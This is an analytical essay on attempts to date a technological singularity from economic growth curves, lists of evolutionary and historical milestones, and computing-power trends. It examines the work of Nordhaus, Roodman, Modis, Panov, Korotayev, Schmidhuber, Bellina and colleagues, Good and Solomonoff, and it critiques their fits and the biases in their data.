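Nordhaus started from the present instead of the distant past. He asked whether fast progress in computing could spread to the rest of the economy, and how economic statistics would change if it did. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. That decline need not raise overall growth much, because people also want food and houses, and production needs energy, labour and materials as well as information.

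The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to a good as it becomes relatively cheaper. Nordhaus imagines an economy with two products, information and handicrafts, in which productivity rises quickly for information and slowly for handicrafts. If the price of information falls by three quarters relative to handicrafts and the elasticity is 2, people buy so much more information that their spending on it quadruples relative to handicrafts. As the relative price keeps falling, information comes to dominate the economy, and total growth approaches the fast rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall in price halves relative spending on information. Even if computers keep improving, handicrafts eventually take up nearly all spending, and total growth falls towards the slow rate.

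The same reasoning applies to production, where firms would have to replace labour and other conventional inputs with ever cheaper information capital. Nordhaus could test for both changes long before any explosion. The industries with the fastest productivity growth should take a rising share of spending, and the mix of inputs should shift towards information capital. He applied several such tests to the United States and concluded that the singularity was "not near".

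These tests have an advantage over curve fitting because they can be used to check for the mechanism and do not require output figures for the Stone Age. Their results can also change, since elasticities can rise if machines learn to do work that once needed people, and Nordhaus proposed updating the tests as new data arrive. His conclusion covers the American economy up to the mid-2010s and may not apply to the AI systems that came later.

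### Recent growth against the curves

Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two values imply a growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047.

| Year | Years left to 2047 | Growth on the line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 47 | 3.8% |
| 2019 | 28 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 21 | 8.5% |
| 2037 | 10 | 18% |

On this line, output should have grown about two and a half times between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, growing by an average of 3.7 per cent a year. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) uses World Bank data to put growth at 2.7 per cent in 2014. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) finds that the rate has been settling towards about 2.5 per cent, at which output would double about every 27 years and never reach a singularity. Roodman's 2026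 abstract calls 2.5 per cent or less a reasonable expectation for this century if one ignores the long historical record.

*Hyperbolic growth* quotes a comment that compares growth rates across doublings of the world economy. The economy grew by around 6 per cent in 1965 and has since doubled three times, while its growth rate has fallen to about 3.5 per cent. With Roodman's exponent, three doublings should have roughly tripled the rate, to about 19 per cent. The gap is exaggerated because 1965 was an unusually good year, but even a starting rate of 4 per cent should have risen to more than 12 per cent.

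Slower economic growth delays the date, just as slower population growth does. If the economy grows by 3.5 per cent in 2026, the rule of dividing 1.8 by the growth rate puts t* about 51 years away, in the late 2070s.

Defenders can explain the slowdown without giving up the feedback. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years. He attributes the difference to the demographic transition. A commenter on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs ever more researchers, and acceleration needs their number to rise with output.

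The demographic transition broke that loop, and Alexander thinks artificial intelligence might restore it. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth of 30 per cent or more by 2043. But the model reaches that figure by projecting forward a feedback loop that had already weakened before 2019. If machines restore the loop, the timing will depend on when they can do the work, which cannot be inferred from past output.

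## Dates from lists of evolutionary and historical milestones

Several authors have tried to measure the pace of change more directly than through population or output. They list the major events in the history of life and humanity, measure the gaps between them, and calculate when the gaps would shrink to nothing. The resulting dates range from 1921 to 2064.

The American historian Henry Adams made an early calculation of this kind in his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the previous phase's length. If a mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next one about 4, so human thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in 2025. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century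 Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, thinks this was probably the earliest attempt to find a singularity in data from human history, and notes that 2025 is close to the modern dates.

The closeness is an accident, because the length of time found by taking a square root depends on the unit used. If Adams had counted 3,600 months instead of 300 years, the electrical phase would have lasted 60 months, and his limit would have fallen in 1905, four years before the essay appeared. Later authors assumed that each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, which gives the same date in any unit.

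### How Modis built his list

Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant, started with 20 milestones that he and his colleagues had brainstormed. Critics objected that the choice could be biased. Modis (2002) then collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for him. Modis added a list of his own, partly because the others had almost nothing on the twentieth century.

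The lists often disagreed about dates, with figures for the Big Bang ranging from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis sorted the dates into time bins that grow wider further back in time, choosing them so that each held one cluster of events. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones. This procedure probably explains some odd dates. The cluster that includes the extinction of the dinosaurs also contains several early primates, so its milestone is dated to 54.6 million years ago, although Modis's sources put the extinction at about 65 million.

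To turn the dates into a measure of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is proportional to one divided by the gap that follows. An event followed by another after 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100. His "complexity" is thus just the milestone rate, which depends only on the spacing of the events.

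Modis plotted these values against each milestone's sequence number instead of its year, and fitted two curves. On the exponential curve, each gap is a little less than half as long as the one before. The coming gaps are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and the whole series adds up to about 25 years. A curve that is exponential when plotted by milestone is therefore hyperbolic when plotted by year, and it has a t*.

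Modis put that date at about 2026 and thought it absurd that all future change could happen within one lifetime. He preferred a logistic curve, which also fitted somewhat better. On that curve, change was fastest around 1990, and the next milestones would come after gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. When he applied the same method to 13 transitions chosen by Richard Coren, the fastest change fell around 1860.

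Modis had counted the gaps between future milestones from the time of writing, but by his own definition they begin at the last milestone, which he dated to 1995. His update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, written twenty years later, gives the dates counted from 1995. On the exponential curve, milestones were due in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis has seen none of them. The exponential series would have ended in about 2020 instead of 2026.

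### What Kurzweil plotted

Modis published a popular version of the list in *The Futurist* in 2003, and Kurzweil used it for a graph in *The Singularity Is Near* two years later. Kurzweil omitted the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way, which left the 27 entries of the Modis–Kurzweil list. The horizontal axis of his graph shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time to the next one. Both axes run in powers of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line.

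Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on computing power and did not calculate where the line ends. Korotayev thinks Kurzweil missed the date in his own graph because he plotted the gaps between milestones instead of their rate. The shrinking gaps look undramatic, while the rate shoots upwards just as 1/x does in the graph of a mathematical singularity that Kurzweil printed a few pages later. Another graph in the book shows a similar series, but Korotayev could not analyse it because he could not trace its source.

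### Panov's list

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented his own list at a Moscow seminar in November 2003, without knowing about Modis's. It contains 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the end of the communist bloc. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, admits that there is no exact method for choosing them and calls the list a proposal for discussion. He adds that any date in it could move by up to 30 per cent, relative to the present, without harming the analysis.

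Korotayev compared the sources behind the two lists and found no overlap. Modis used only Western works published in English. Of the 30 works that Panov cites in his original Russian article, 18 are by Russian scientists, 9 are Western works in Russian translation, and only 3 are in English. (Panov's English article adds some Western references, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, so Korotayev used the Russian version.) The entries differ a good deal too:

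| Event | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov list |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million years ago | 590–510 million years ago |
| First flowering plants | 139 million years ago | Not listed |
| End of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
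| Use of fire | 325,000 years ago | 700,000–600,000 years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Steam power and industry | 1775 | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 1900 | Not listed |
| Mid-twentieth century | 1950 (DNA, transistor, nuclear energy) | 1950 (information revolution) |
| Last entry | 1995 (internet, human genome) | 1991 (end of the communist bloc) |

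Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both lists. At least seven of the Modis–Kurzweil milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list. The two lists agree best on the last 12,000 years or so, where both include farming, writing, the age of Buddha and the Greek city states, the fall of Rome, and the Renaissance. They differ most between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, a period for which Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven.

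### Panov's geometric series

Panov assumed that the time left until t* shrinks by the same factor at every revolution. His formula is

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ,

where tₙ is the date of revolution number n, T is the length of the whole series (about four billion years), and α is the factor. After one revolution the time left is T/α, after two it is T/α², and so on. The gaps between revolutions shrink by the same factor, so their sum is finite. Panov's best fit was α = 2.67 ± 0.15.

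The end of his list shows how this produces a date. The information revolution of 1950 and the end of the communist bloc in 1991 are 41 years apart. If each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last, the next phases last 15.4 years, 5.8 years, 2.2 years and so on. These add up to 41 divided by 1.67, or about 25 years, which puts t* in 2016. This date follows from Panov's figures, but he did not publish it.

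His published date for the whole series is 2004, plus or minus 15 years. He also has a date of 2064 for human history alone, starting from the Middle Palaeolithic. Korotayev presents this date alongside the first in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. The two dates come from the same formula and are 60 years apart, four times the published margin.

The difference arises because Panov used the whole series rather than starting from the last gap. He looked for the t* that makes the time left before it shrink as evenly as possible from event to event. Over the ten steps from the origin of life to the Neanderthals, about 125,000 years ago, the time left shrinks by an average factor of 2.8 per step. Over the nine steps from then to 1991, the average factor is again 2.8 if t* is 2004, which leaves 13 years after 1991, but only 2.3 if t* is 2064, which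 leaves 73. The long series therefore favours an early date, because the time left then shrinks about as fast in human history as in biological evolution. Without the biological events, a slower rate and a later date fit well. Choosing 2004 assumes that the spacing of events such as the rise of the reptiles helps to date a turning point in human history.

Panov was more interested in the origin of life than in the future. He extended the series back one step to estimate how long the chemistry that preceded life took, and got five to seven billion years. The Earth is only about 4.6 billion years old, and other evidence suggests that the chemistry took less than 200 million years here. Panov proposed that the chemistry began on older planets and that its products reached the Earth through space. A simpler explanation is that the pattern does not extend back before life. Panov warned that his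 formula describes the past without explaining it, and that nobody should use it for serious predictions about the far future.

### Korotayev's two equations

Korotayev fitted the milestone rates of both lists in the same way in 2018, assigning each rate to the year in which the gap begins. The results were

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list, and

rate = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list.

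R² was about 0.999 for Panov's list too. Korotayev had let the exponent on the years remaining vary, as von Foerster did for population. The best-fitting exponents were 1.003 and 1.01, so close to 1 that he dropped them.

The constant in these equations is the number of years left until t* divided by the number of years until the next milestone. If it is 2, each new milestone arrives when half of the remaining time has passed, so milestones come about once in a thousand years when t* is 2,000 years away and about once a century when it is 200 years away. Calculating this ratio for each entry in the Modis–Kurzweil list, with t* set to 2029, tests how well the equation fits. If the equation were exact, the ratio would always be 2.054.

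| Milestone | Years left to 2029 | Years to next milestone | Years left divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 2.0 |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 3.0 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 |
| Agriculture | 11,029 | 6,093 | 1.8 |
| Industrial revolution | 254 | 125 | 2.0 |
| Modern physics | 129 | 50 | 2.6 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 79 | 45 | 1.8 |

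The answers vary by more than a factor of two, which hardly affects R² but greatly affects the date. With a constant of 2.054, the last three gaps in the list would individually give a t* of 2032, 2003 and 2042, and the date of 2029 is a compromise between them.

For Panov's list, the last gap happens to agree with the fitted date. Multiplying that gap of 41 years by 1.886 gives 77 years, and 77 years after 1950 is 2027. Panov got a date 23 years earlier, 2004, from the same list because he fitted the dates of the events, while Korotayev fitted the gaps between them.

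### The case for a real regularity

Korotayev at first had serious doubts about this work, and he still objects to some of the milestones Modis and Panov chose and how they dated them. He changed his mind after fitting an equation to each list. Modis and Panov had worked independently, used different sources and chosen different events, and neither had tried to fit this curve, yet their lists gave nearly the same constant, power and date. World population had followed an equation of the same form, with a power of 0.99 and a date of 2027. Korotayev concluded that a simple law had governed the acceleration of change on Earth for four billion years.

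He puts less weight on the dates than on the shape of the curve, and says there must be a good deal of coincidence in the dates' agreement. That is sensible, because the dates move easily. The shape is better evidence, but the power of 1 isn't a separate discovery, because the milestone rate is inversely proportional to the time left whenever gaps shrink by a constant factor. So the similarity between the two lists is that their gaps shrink by a roughly constant factor, and critics suspect that the way people choose milestones would produce this by itself.

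The lists' ideas are also less independent than their sources. Panov took the historical part of his list from schemes by the historian Igor Diakonov and by Kapitza, the physicist who modelled population growth. Both had already argued that history was accelerating. Diakonov had written of a "singularity of history" in the near future, and Kapitza had estimated that each phase of human development is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov's factor of 2.67 falls inside that range. He presents this agreement as confirmation of the earlier work, but a list built on Diakonov's and Kapitza's schemes was likely to agree with them.

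The agreement with population may have a cause. Korotayev reports Alexey Fomin's finding that, during the human part of Panov's series, world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from one revolution to the next. The gaps between the revolutions shrank by nearly the same factor.

A simplified population curve, 200 billion/(2027 − t), shows why these two factors should match. On this curve, population is 1 billion in 1827, 2.7 billion in 1953 and 7.3 billion in 2000. The first 2.7-fold increase takes 126 years and the second takes 47, which is 2.7 times shorter. If a revolution happens each time population grows 2.7-fold, the gaps between revolutions must also shrink by a factor of 2.7, so the milestone rate rises in proportion to population. Panov's entries for this period fall in about 1835, 1950 and 1991, with gaps of 115 and 41 years.

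This fits Kremer's assumption that more people produce more inventions. Korotayev tested it by comparing population with the milestone rate in Panov's series and found a correlation of 0.997. The most recent entries largely determine that figure, because the early rates are all close to zero. He found a similar correlation, 0.992, for Leonid Grinin's list of technological transitions. Grinin includes almost twice as many events since the beginning of farming as Panov does, so the successive gaps between his events shrink by a smaller factor, about 1.65.

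Fomin's link is the best reason to think that the human part of the lists measures something real. It cannot explain the earlier part, because there were no people for more than 99 per cent of the four billion years. A different cause would have had to produce the same curve, with the same t*, before humans appeared. The link also suggests that the milestone rate should have stopped following its hyperbola when population did, in the early 1970s, which is consistent with Korotayev's view that t* marks a slowdown.

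Some authors nevertheless use these dates to support forecasts about machines. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level artificial intelligence by 2027–2029 close to one. Those are the years in Korotayev's two equations, but the equations describe the spacing of past events and cannot be used to predict which event comes next. Neither list of events includes a measurement of what machines can do.

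### Past dates and a new milestone

Some of the dates from milestone lists have already passed, including Panov's 2004. In 2001, a year before Modis's article, Sergey Grinchenko published a date of 1981, which he got by applying a different method to his own series of evolutionary steps. He interpreted the years since then as a period of slowing evolution. These dates are hard to refute because a turning point in the pace of history may not be visible at the time, whereas an infinite population would be.

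The 2029 equation is easier to check. It gives a gap of about 17 years after 1995, the last date in the Modis–Kurzweil list, so the next milestone was due around 2012. Modis has since published a shorter list of 14 milestones, from fire to artificial intelligence, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026). He dates the last one, which also covers big data and social media, to 2023. If he is right that this was the next milestone, it came about eleven years late. With the constant kept at 2.054, a gap of 28 years after 1995 moves t* from 2029 to about 2052.

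Modis also revised much older dates. His original list has *Homo sapiens* appearing 555,000 years ago and people mastering fire 325,000 years ago. The new one puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. This reversal hardly changes t*, which depends mainly on the last few gaps between milestones.

The two ways of extending the series now give very different dates for the next milestone. With t* left at 2029, Korotayev's equation puts it in 2026, only three years after artificial intelligence. Modis's logistic curve puts it around 2050, and he expects it to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

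## How much a milestone list can show

The lists that Modis and Panov drew up shortly after 2000 cover four billion years or more. People know recent events in more detail than distant ones, so such a list could become denser towards the present even if history had not accelerated.

### What memory alone would produce

Suppose that a compiler remembers the past in such a way that each milestone is r times younger than the one before. After a milestone of age a, the next has age a/r, and the gap between them is a − a/r, or a(r − 1)/r. The milestone rate is one divided by this gap:

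rate = [r/(r − 1)]/a.

The age a is the year the compiler drew up the list minus the year of the milestone. The formula is therefore a perfect hyperbola, and its t* is the year of the list.

If r is 2, the constant r/(r − 1) is also 2. A compiler working in the year 2000 would produce a list like this:

| Milestone | Age in 2000 | Years to next milestone | Age divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | 800 | 2 |
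| 1200 | 800 | 400 | 2 |
| 1600 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 1800 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 1900 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1950 | 50 | 25 | 2 |

A hyperbola fits this list with an R² of exactly 1 and a t* of 2000. Someone who followed the same rule in 1900 would get a t* of 1900.

For the real lists, Korotayev found a constant of 2.054 for Modis–Kurzweil, which corresponds to an r of 1.95, and 1.886 for Panov, which corresponds to an r of 2.13. The r for Panov's list is too low because Korotayev rounded the power in Panov's equation from 1.01 to 1 without adjusting the constant. Over four billion years, the extra 0.01 changes the rate by about a quarter. With the power held at 1 from the start, the constant for Panov's list is about 1.65 and r is about 2.5, close to the 2.67 that Panov calculated.

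One of Kurzweil's charts of accelerating change stopped about 30 years before his book appeared, so in 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum extended its line to the previous month. According to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the extended line implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by e-mail that a log-log plot of this kind can't validly be extended because its time axis cannot go into the future, and that the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past.

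On a log-log graph of this kind, the gaps between milestones shrink to zero at the present only if they are proportional to age, as they are under the memory rule. If milestones had come once a century, the gaps would form a flat line right up to the present. The writer Kevin Kelly therefore went too far when he argued in The Technium that any such graph has its singularity at "now". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he was comparing the future to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. His two replies answer the objection to 2045, but they also mean that the chart does not support that date or any other.

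The simple memory rule does not explain why Korotayev's dates of 2029 and 2027 are more than twenty years later than the lists, but a small change to the rule does. Compilers may hesitate to call very recent events historic. To allow for this, each gap can be set to half the sum of the milestone's age and 30 years, instead of half the age alone. The ages then run 930, 450, 210, 90, 30 and 0, the last gap is 30 years, and t* falls 30 years after the list.

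### Schmidhuber's convergence in 2040

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber both proposed a date of this kind and explained why it might be an illusion. In *The New AI* he extrapolated from the greatest moments in the history of computing to an "Omega point" around 2040, and called the result a naive guess driven by wishful thinking. He extended the pattern back 40,000 years in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). His unit is a human lifetime of 80 years, and each event is half as far from 2040 as the one before:

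| Lifetimes before 2040 | Year | Some of the events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Renaissance, Reformation |
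| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

A later version, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), continues the list to about 2030. Schmidhuber suggests that self-improving programs might then start a runaway evolution of machine intelligence.

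Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent of its distance from 2040. This is more generous than it looks, because the margins cover about 29 per cent of a timeline on which every halving of the distance to 2040 takes up the same length. If someone could choose from three unrelated events in each interval, at least one would fall inside the margin nearly two-thirds of the time. Schmidhuber names several events for most of his dates, and some still fall outside the margins. The margin around 1400 runs from 1336 to 1464, but the Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late thirteenth century and the Reformation began in 1517.

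Schmidhuber warns readers to treat the list with skepticism. He notes that he was born in 1963, may not live long past 2040, and would very much like to see the Omega point, so he might have picked a pattern that suits his wishes. He also suggests that individuals and history books may allocate the same amount of memory to each interval, although each is twice as long as the one after it, which is the memory rule with r equal to 2.

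His example is a historian in 1525. Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the historian had kept halving the gaps, to 12, 6 and 3 years, he would have expected history to converge around 1540. He would also have considered other events important, most of which people have since forgotten.

Schmidhuber mentions another plausible kind of forgetting, in which the number of remembered events older than a given age halves whenever that age doubles. This rule also puts t* in the year the list was compiled, but it makes the milestone rate rise as 1/a² instead of 1/a. The powers of 1/a for the two real lists are 1.003 and 1.01, so of the two rules, only his main one could have produced those lists.

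### Choosing the events

Kurzweil's chart counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as steps towards the singularity. The biologist PZ Myers, quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), objected to this choice of events. He pointed out that the lineage of cows has similar divisions and kept pace with ours for the first few billion years, and asked whether cows were also on course for the singularity.

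The Modis–Kurzweil list is open to the same objection. Its nine entries from 54.6 million to 105,700 years ago all include a step towards modern humans, from the first primates to the first burials. Anyone who traces the lineage of a living species passes from large, old groups to smaller, younger ones, so the steps tend to get closer together whichever species they choose. Panov's list also follows the human lineage from the spread of apes onwards. Myers's objection weakens the claim that one law has governed change for four billion years, but it hardly affects the date, because these events are too old to influence t* much.

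The main reply to both critics is that Modis and Panov worked separately and shared no sources. This makes it unlikely that one man's tastes created the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both men shared. Schmidhuber raised this point about the historians Kurzweil relied on, who were all contemporaries. Modis and Panov also looked back from almost the same year, and both lists have an entry for 1950 and end in the 1990s. If people generally share a bias in how they remember the past, independent lists will agree because of it, so their agreement isn't evidence against the bias.

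Korotayev has also addressed the role of perception. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of a book that Korotayev edited with LePoire, Harper (2020) says that Korotayev's closing chapter clearly shows the hyperbolic pattern to be real. World population is the strongest evidence that the pattern is real, because the estimates don't depend on which events a historian considers important. But it supports only the human part of the lists.

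### How little the fit says about the date

Of the 27 events in the Modis–Kurzweil list, 22 are too old to help determine the singularity date, t*. Moving t* from 2029 to 2060 changes the time between any of these events and t* by about 3 per cent at most, while the gaps between events typically differ from the fitted curve by about 20 per cent. The last event has no gap after it, so only four are left to determine t*: the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, modern physics, and the DNA and nuclear age.

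Fitting Korotayev's equation to the 26 gaps with three different dates, and with the power held at 1, gives almost the same R² each time:

| Assumed t* | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2060 | 0.9987 |

R² is so high because the gaps range from six billion years down to 45 years, and on a logarithmic scale an error of 20 per cent is tiny compared with that range. The 95 per cent range for t* is more informative, and it runs from about 2004 to 2057 if the errors are independent and about equally large in percentage terms.

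Changing a single entry has a large effect on the best-fitting date, again with the power held at 1 and with the middle of each of Panov's date ranges:

| Data used | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov list |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps | 2027 | 2019 |
| Last gap left out | 2003 | 2025 |
| Modis's milestone for 2023 added | 2043 | — |

R² rounds to 0.999 for all three versions of the Modis–Kurzweil list. The first row also shows how sensitive the date is to the power. Korotayev got 2027 for Panov's list with a power of 1.01, and fixing the power at 1 moves the date back by eight years.

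Without its last gap, the Modis–Kurzweil list gives a t* in the year Modis published the popular version, as the memory rule predicts. Including that gap, the 45 years between 1950 and 1995, moves t* to the late 2020s. The gap may reflect a compiler's reluctance to name recent milestones, or a real slowdown. The t* for Panov's list does not move back to the list's own year in the same way, although 2000 would fit almost as well as 2025. The comparison therefore supports the memory explanation for the Modis–Kurzweil list but is inconclusive for Panov's.

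Assumptions about the end of the curve can matter even more than the data. Harper describes a chapter in which Sergey Dobrolyubov accepts the general hyperbolic pattern but questions the rate of change close to the singularity, and his model gives a date of 3930.

### A model of combinations

Bellina and colleagues tried to explain the hyperbola instead of only fitting it. They started from the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Three elements can form seven combinations: three single elements, three pairs and one set of three. M elements can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so each new element roughly doubles the number.

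Large combinations are less likely to succeed, so the model gives a combination of i elements the weight αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. The weighted total is (1 + α)^M − 1. If M is the number of milestones so far, and the −1 is small enough to ignore, milestones accumulate according to

dM/dt = νe^(βM),

where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α and ν sets the time scale. The left-hand side is the milestone rate. Calling it ρ and differentiating once more gives dρ/dt = βρ², whose solution is a hyperbola:

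ρ = 1/[β(t* − t)].

Bellina and colleagues estimated α at 0.670 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.837 for Panov's. They interpret α as the success rate of combinations, and take the closeness of the two values as a sign that a similar process underlies both lists.

The derivation shows that combining elements can produce a hyperbola, but it is weak evidence that this process produced the milestone lists. The same equation fits any list whose gaps shrink by a constant factor, including one shaped by what people remember. Some of the milestones also don't seem to be elements that could combine. For example, the Modis–Kurzweil list includes the Cambrian explosion and the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which did not combine to produce anything later.

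They applied related models to population and output. For population they kept only the pairs, whose number grows with the square of population, on the grounds that reproduction involves two people. But the number of couples grows in proportion to population, not its square, so Kremer's account of people and inventions is more convincing. For output they assumed growth proportional to output multiplied by population, which leads to the quadratic hyperbola. Their dates were:

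| Data | Published t* | Observation from which the curve starts |
|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil list | 2058 ± 18 | 45-year gap after "1970" |
| Panov list | 2016 ± 3 | 40-year gap after 1950 |
| World population | 2084 | 7.79 billion people in 2020 |
| World output | 2048 | Output in 2018 |

The first date, 2058, is almost certainly 20 years too late, because Bellina and colleagues count Modis's ages back from 2020 instead of 2000, which puts the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970. They convert Panov's dates correctly. Counting from 2000 changes the date for the Modis–Kurzweil list to about 2038 and reduces the difference between the two lists from 42 years to 22. The source of the 18-year margin is also unclear, since the stated uncertainty in β accounts for only about one year of it.

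The other two curves do not match the data even at their starting points. The population curve implies an increase of about 120 million people in the next year, while the average annual increase from 2020 to 2023 was about 75 million. Bellina and colleagues describe these two figures as aligned. For output, they compare a predicted annual growth rate of 3.6 per cent with an actual rate of about 3 per cent. But their solution omits a factor of one half, and the curve they fitted grows by 7.2 per cent a year, which is 2 divided by the number of years remaining.

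Their output data also look wrong. They list world output in 2018 as 3.4 million, in billions of dollars, which is more than 40 times Roodman's figure for 2019. A difference in price levels cannot explain so large a gap. If the unit were single dollars, 3.4 million divided among the 169 countries in their data would be about $20,000 each, a plausible income per person. They may have added up the countries' incomes per person by mistake, in which case 2048 isn't a date for world output.

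### Does a step-by-step model avoid the singularity?

Bellina and colleagues doubt all these dates, including their own. They call a reliable estimate almost impossible because the result depends heavily on the last observation. They also argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous, while real milestones arrive one at a time.

To show this, they forecast the next milestones individually. Under the rule, a gap of 45 years is followed by gaps of about 30 and 20 years. Counting from 2015, where they place the internet, they expect milestones in 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 is later than their t* of 2058, they conclude that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to the stepwise model. With the starting date corrected to 1995, the forecasts become 2025 and 2044, and 2025 is close to the year Modis chose for his artificial intelligence milestone.

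However, these forecasts still lead to a singularity. Each gap between milestones is 1.513 times shorter than the one before, so all the future gaps add up to about 88 years. Infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2103, or 2083 with the corrected start. The singularity disappears only if the model moves forward in fixed steps, such as one year at a time.

The event-by-event rule also fails to reproduce the Modis–Kurzweil list, from which it was derived. Shrinking the gaps by a factor of 1.513 at each of 25 steps makes the last gap about 31,000 times shorter than the first, but in the list it is about 130 million times shorter. A factor of 2.05 would come much closer and would return t* to 2038.

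Their remaining data, on patents granted in the United States since 1800, show no singularity. Patents increased rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially afterwards. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of the codes that classify technologies. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, but the number of codes increased only linearly until about 1980. Combining technologies therefore leads to a finite t* only if those combinations add new elements quickly enough.

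Patents are also a useful comparison because the patent office records each one at the time, so the count doesn't depend on which older inventions later historians chose to include. Patents vary greatly in importance, and the American record covers only two centuries, so it can't be used to check early milestones such as the Cambrian explosion. But among the data Bellina and colleagues used, it is the only count of inventions made as they happened, and its growth does not point to a date for the singularity.

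## Dates from computing power and machine intelligence

People kept records of computers at the time, as they did of patents, so engineers know roughly how fast each machine ran and what it cost. Computing power per dollar has grown at least exponentially for decades. An exponential curve doesn't become infinite at any finite date t*, so an author who wants a date must choose a level, such as the computing power of a human brain, and extend the trend to find the year it reaches that level.

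Raising the required level of computing power 1,000 times delays the predicted date by ten doubling times, because a thousandfold increase takes almost exactly ten doublings. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave doubling times of two years for the period after the Second World War, 18 months for the 1980s and about 12 months for the late 1990s. At those rates, the delay is 20, 15 or about 10 years.

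### Good's explosion and Solomonoff's equations

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that people would build one within the twentieth century.

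Good's argument concerns what would happen once the machine exists and includes no growth rate from which to calculate a date. In 1970 he suggested 1993, give or take a decade. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he based this on the number of neurons in the brain and on when fast, cheap components or a good understanding of language might arrive.

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, turned the explosion into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

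dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that money buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large halves it every two years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

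and once c is large, growth is proportional to its square, so the community follows a hyperbola with a finite t*.

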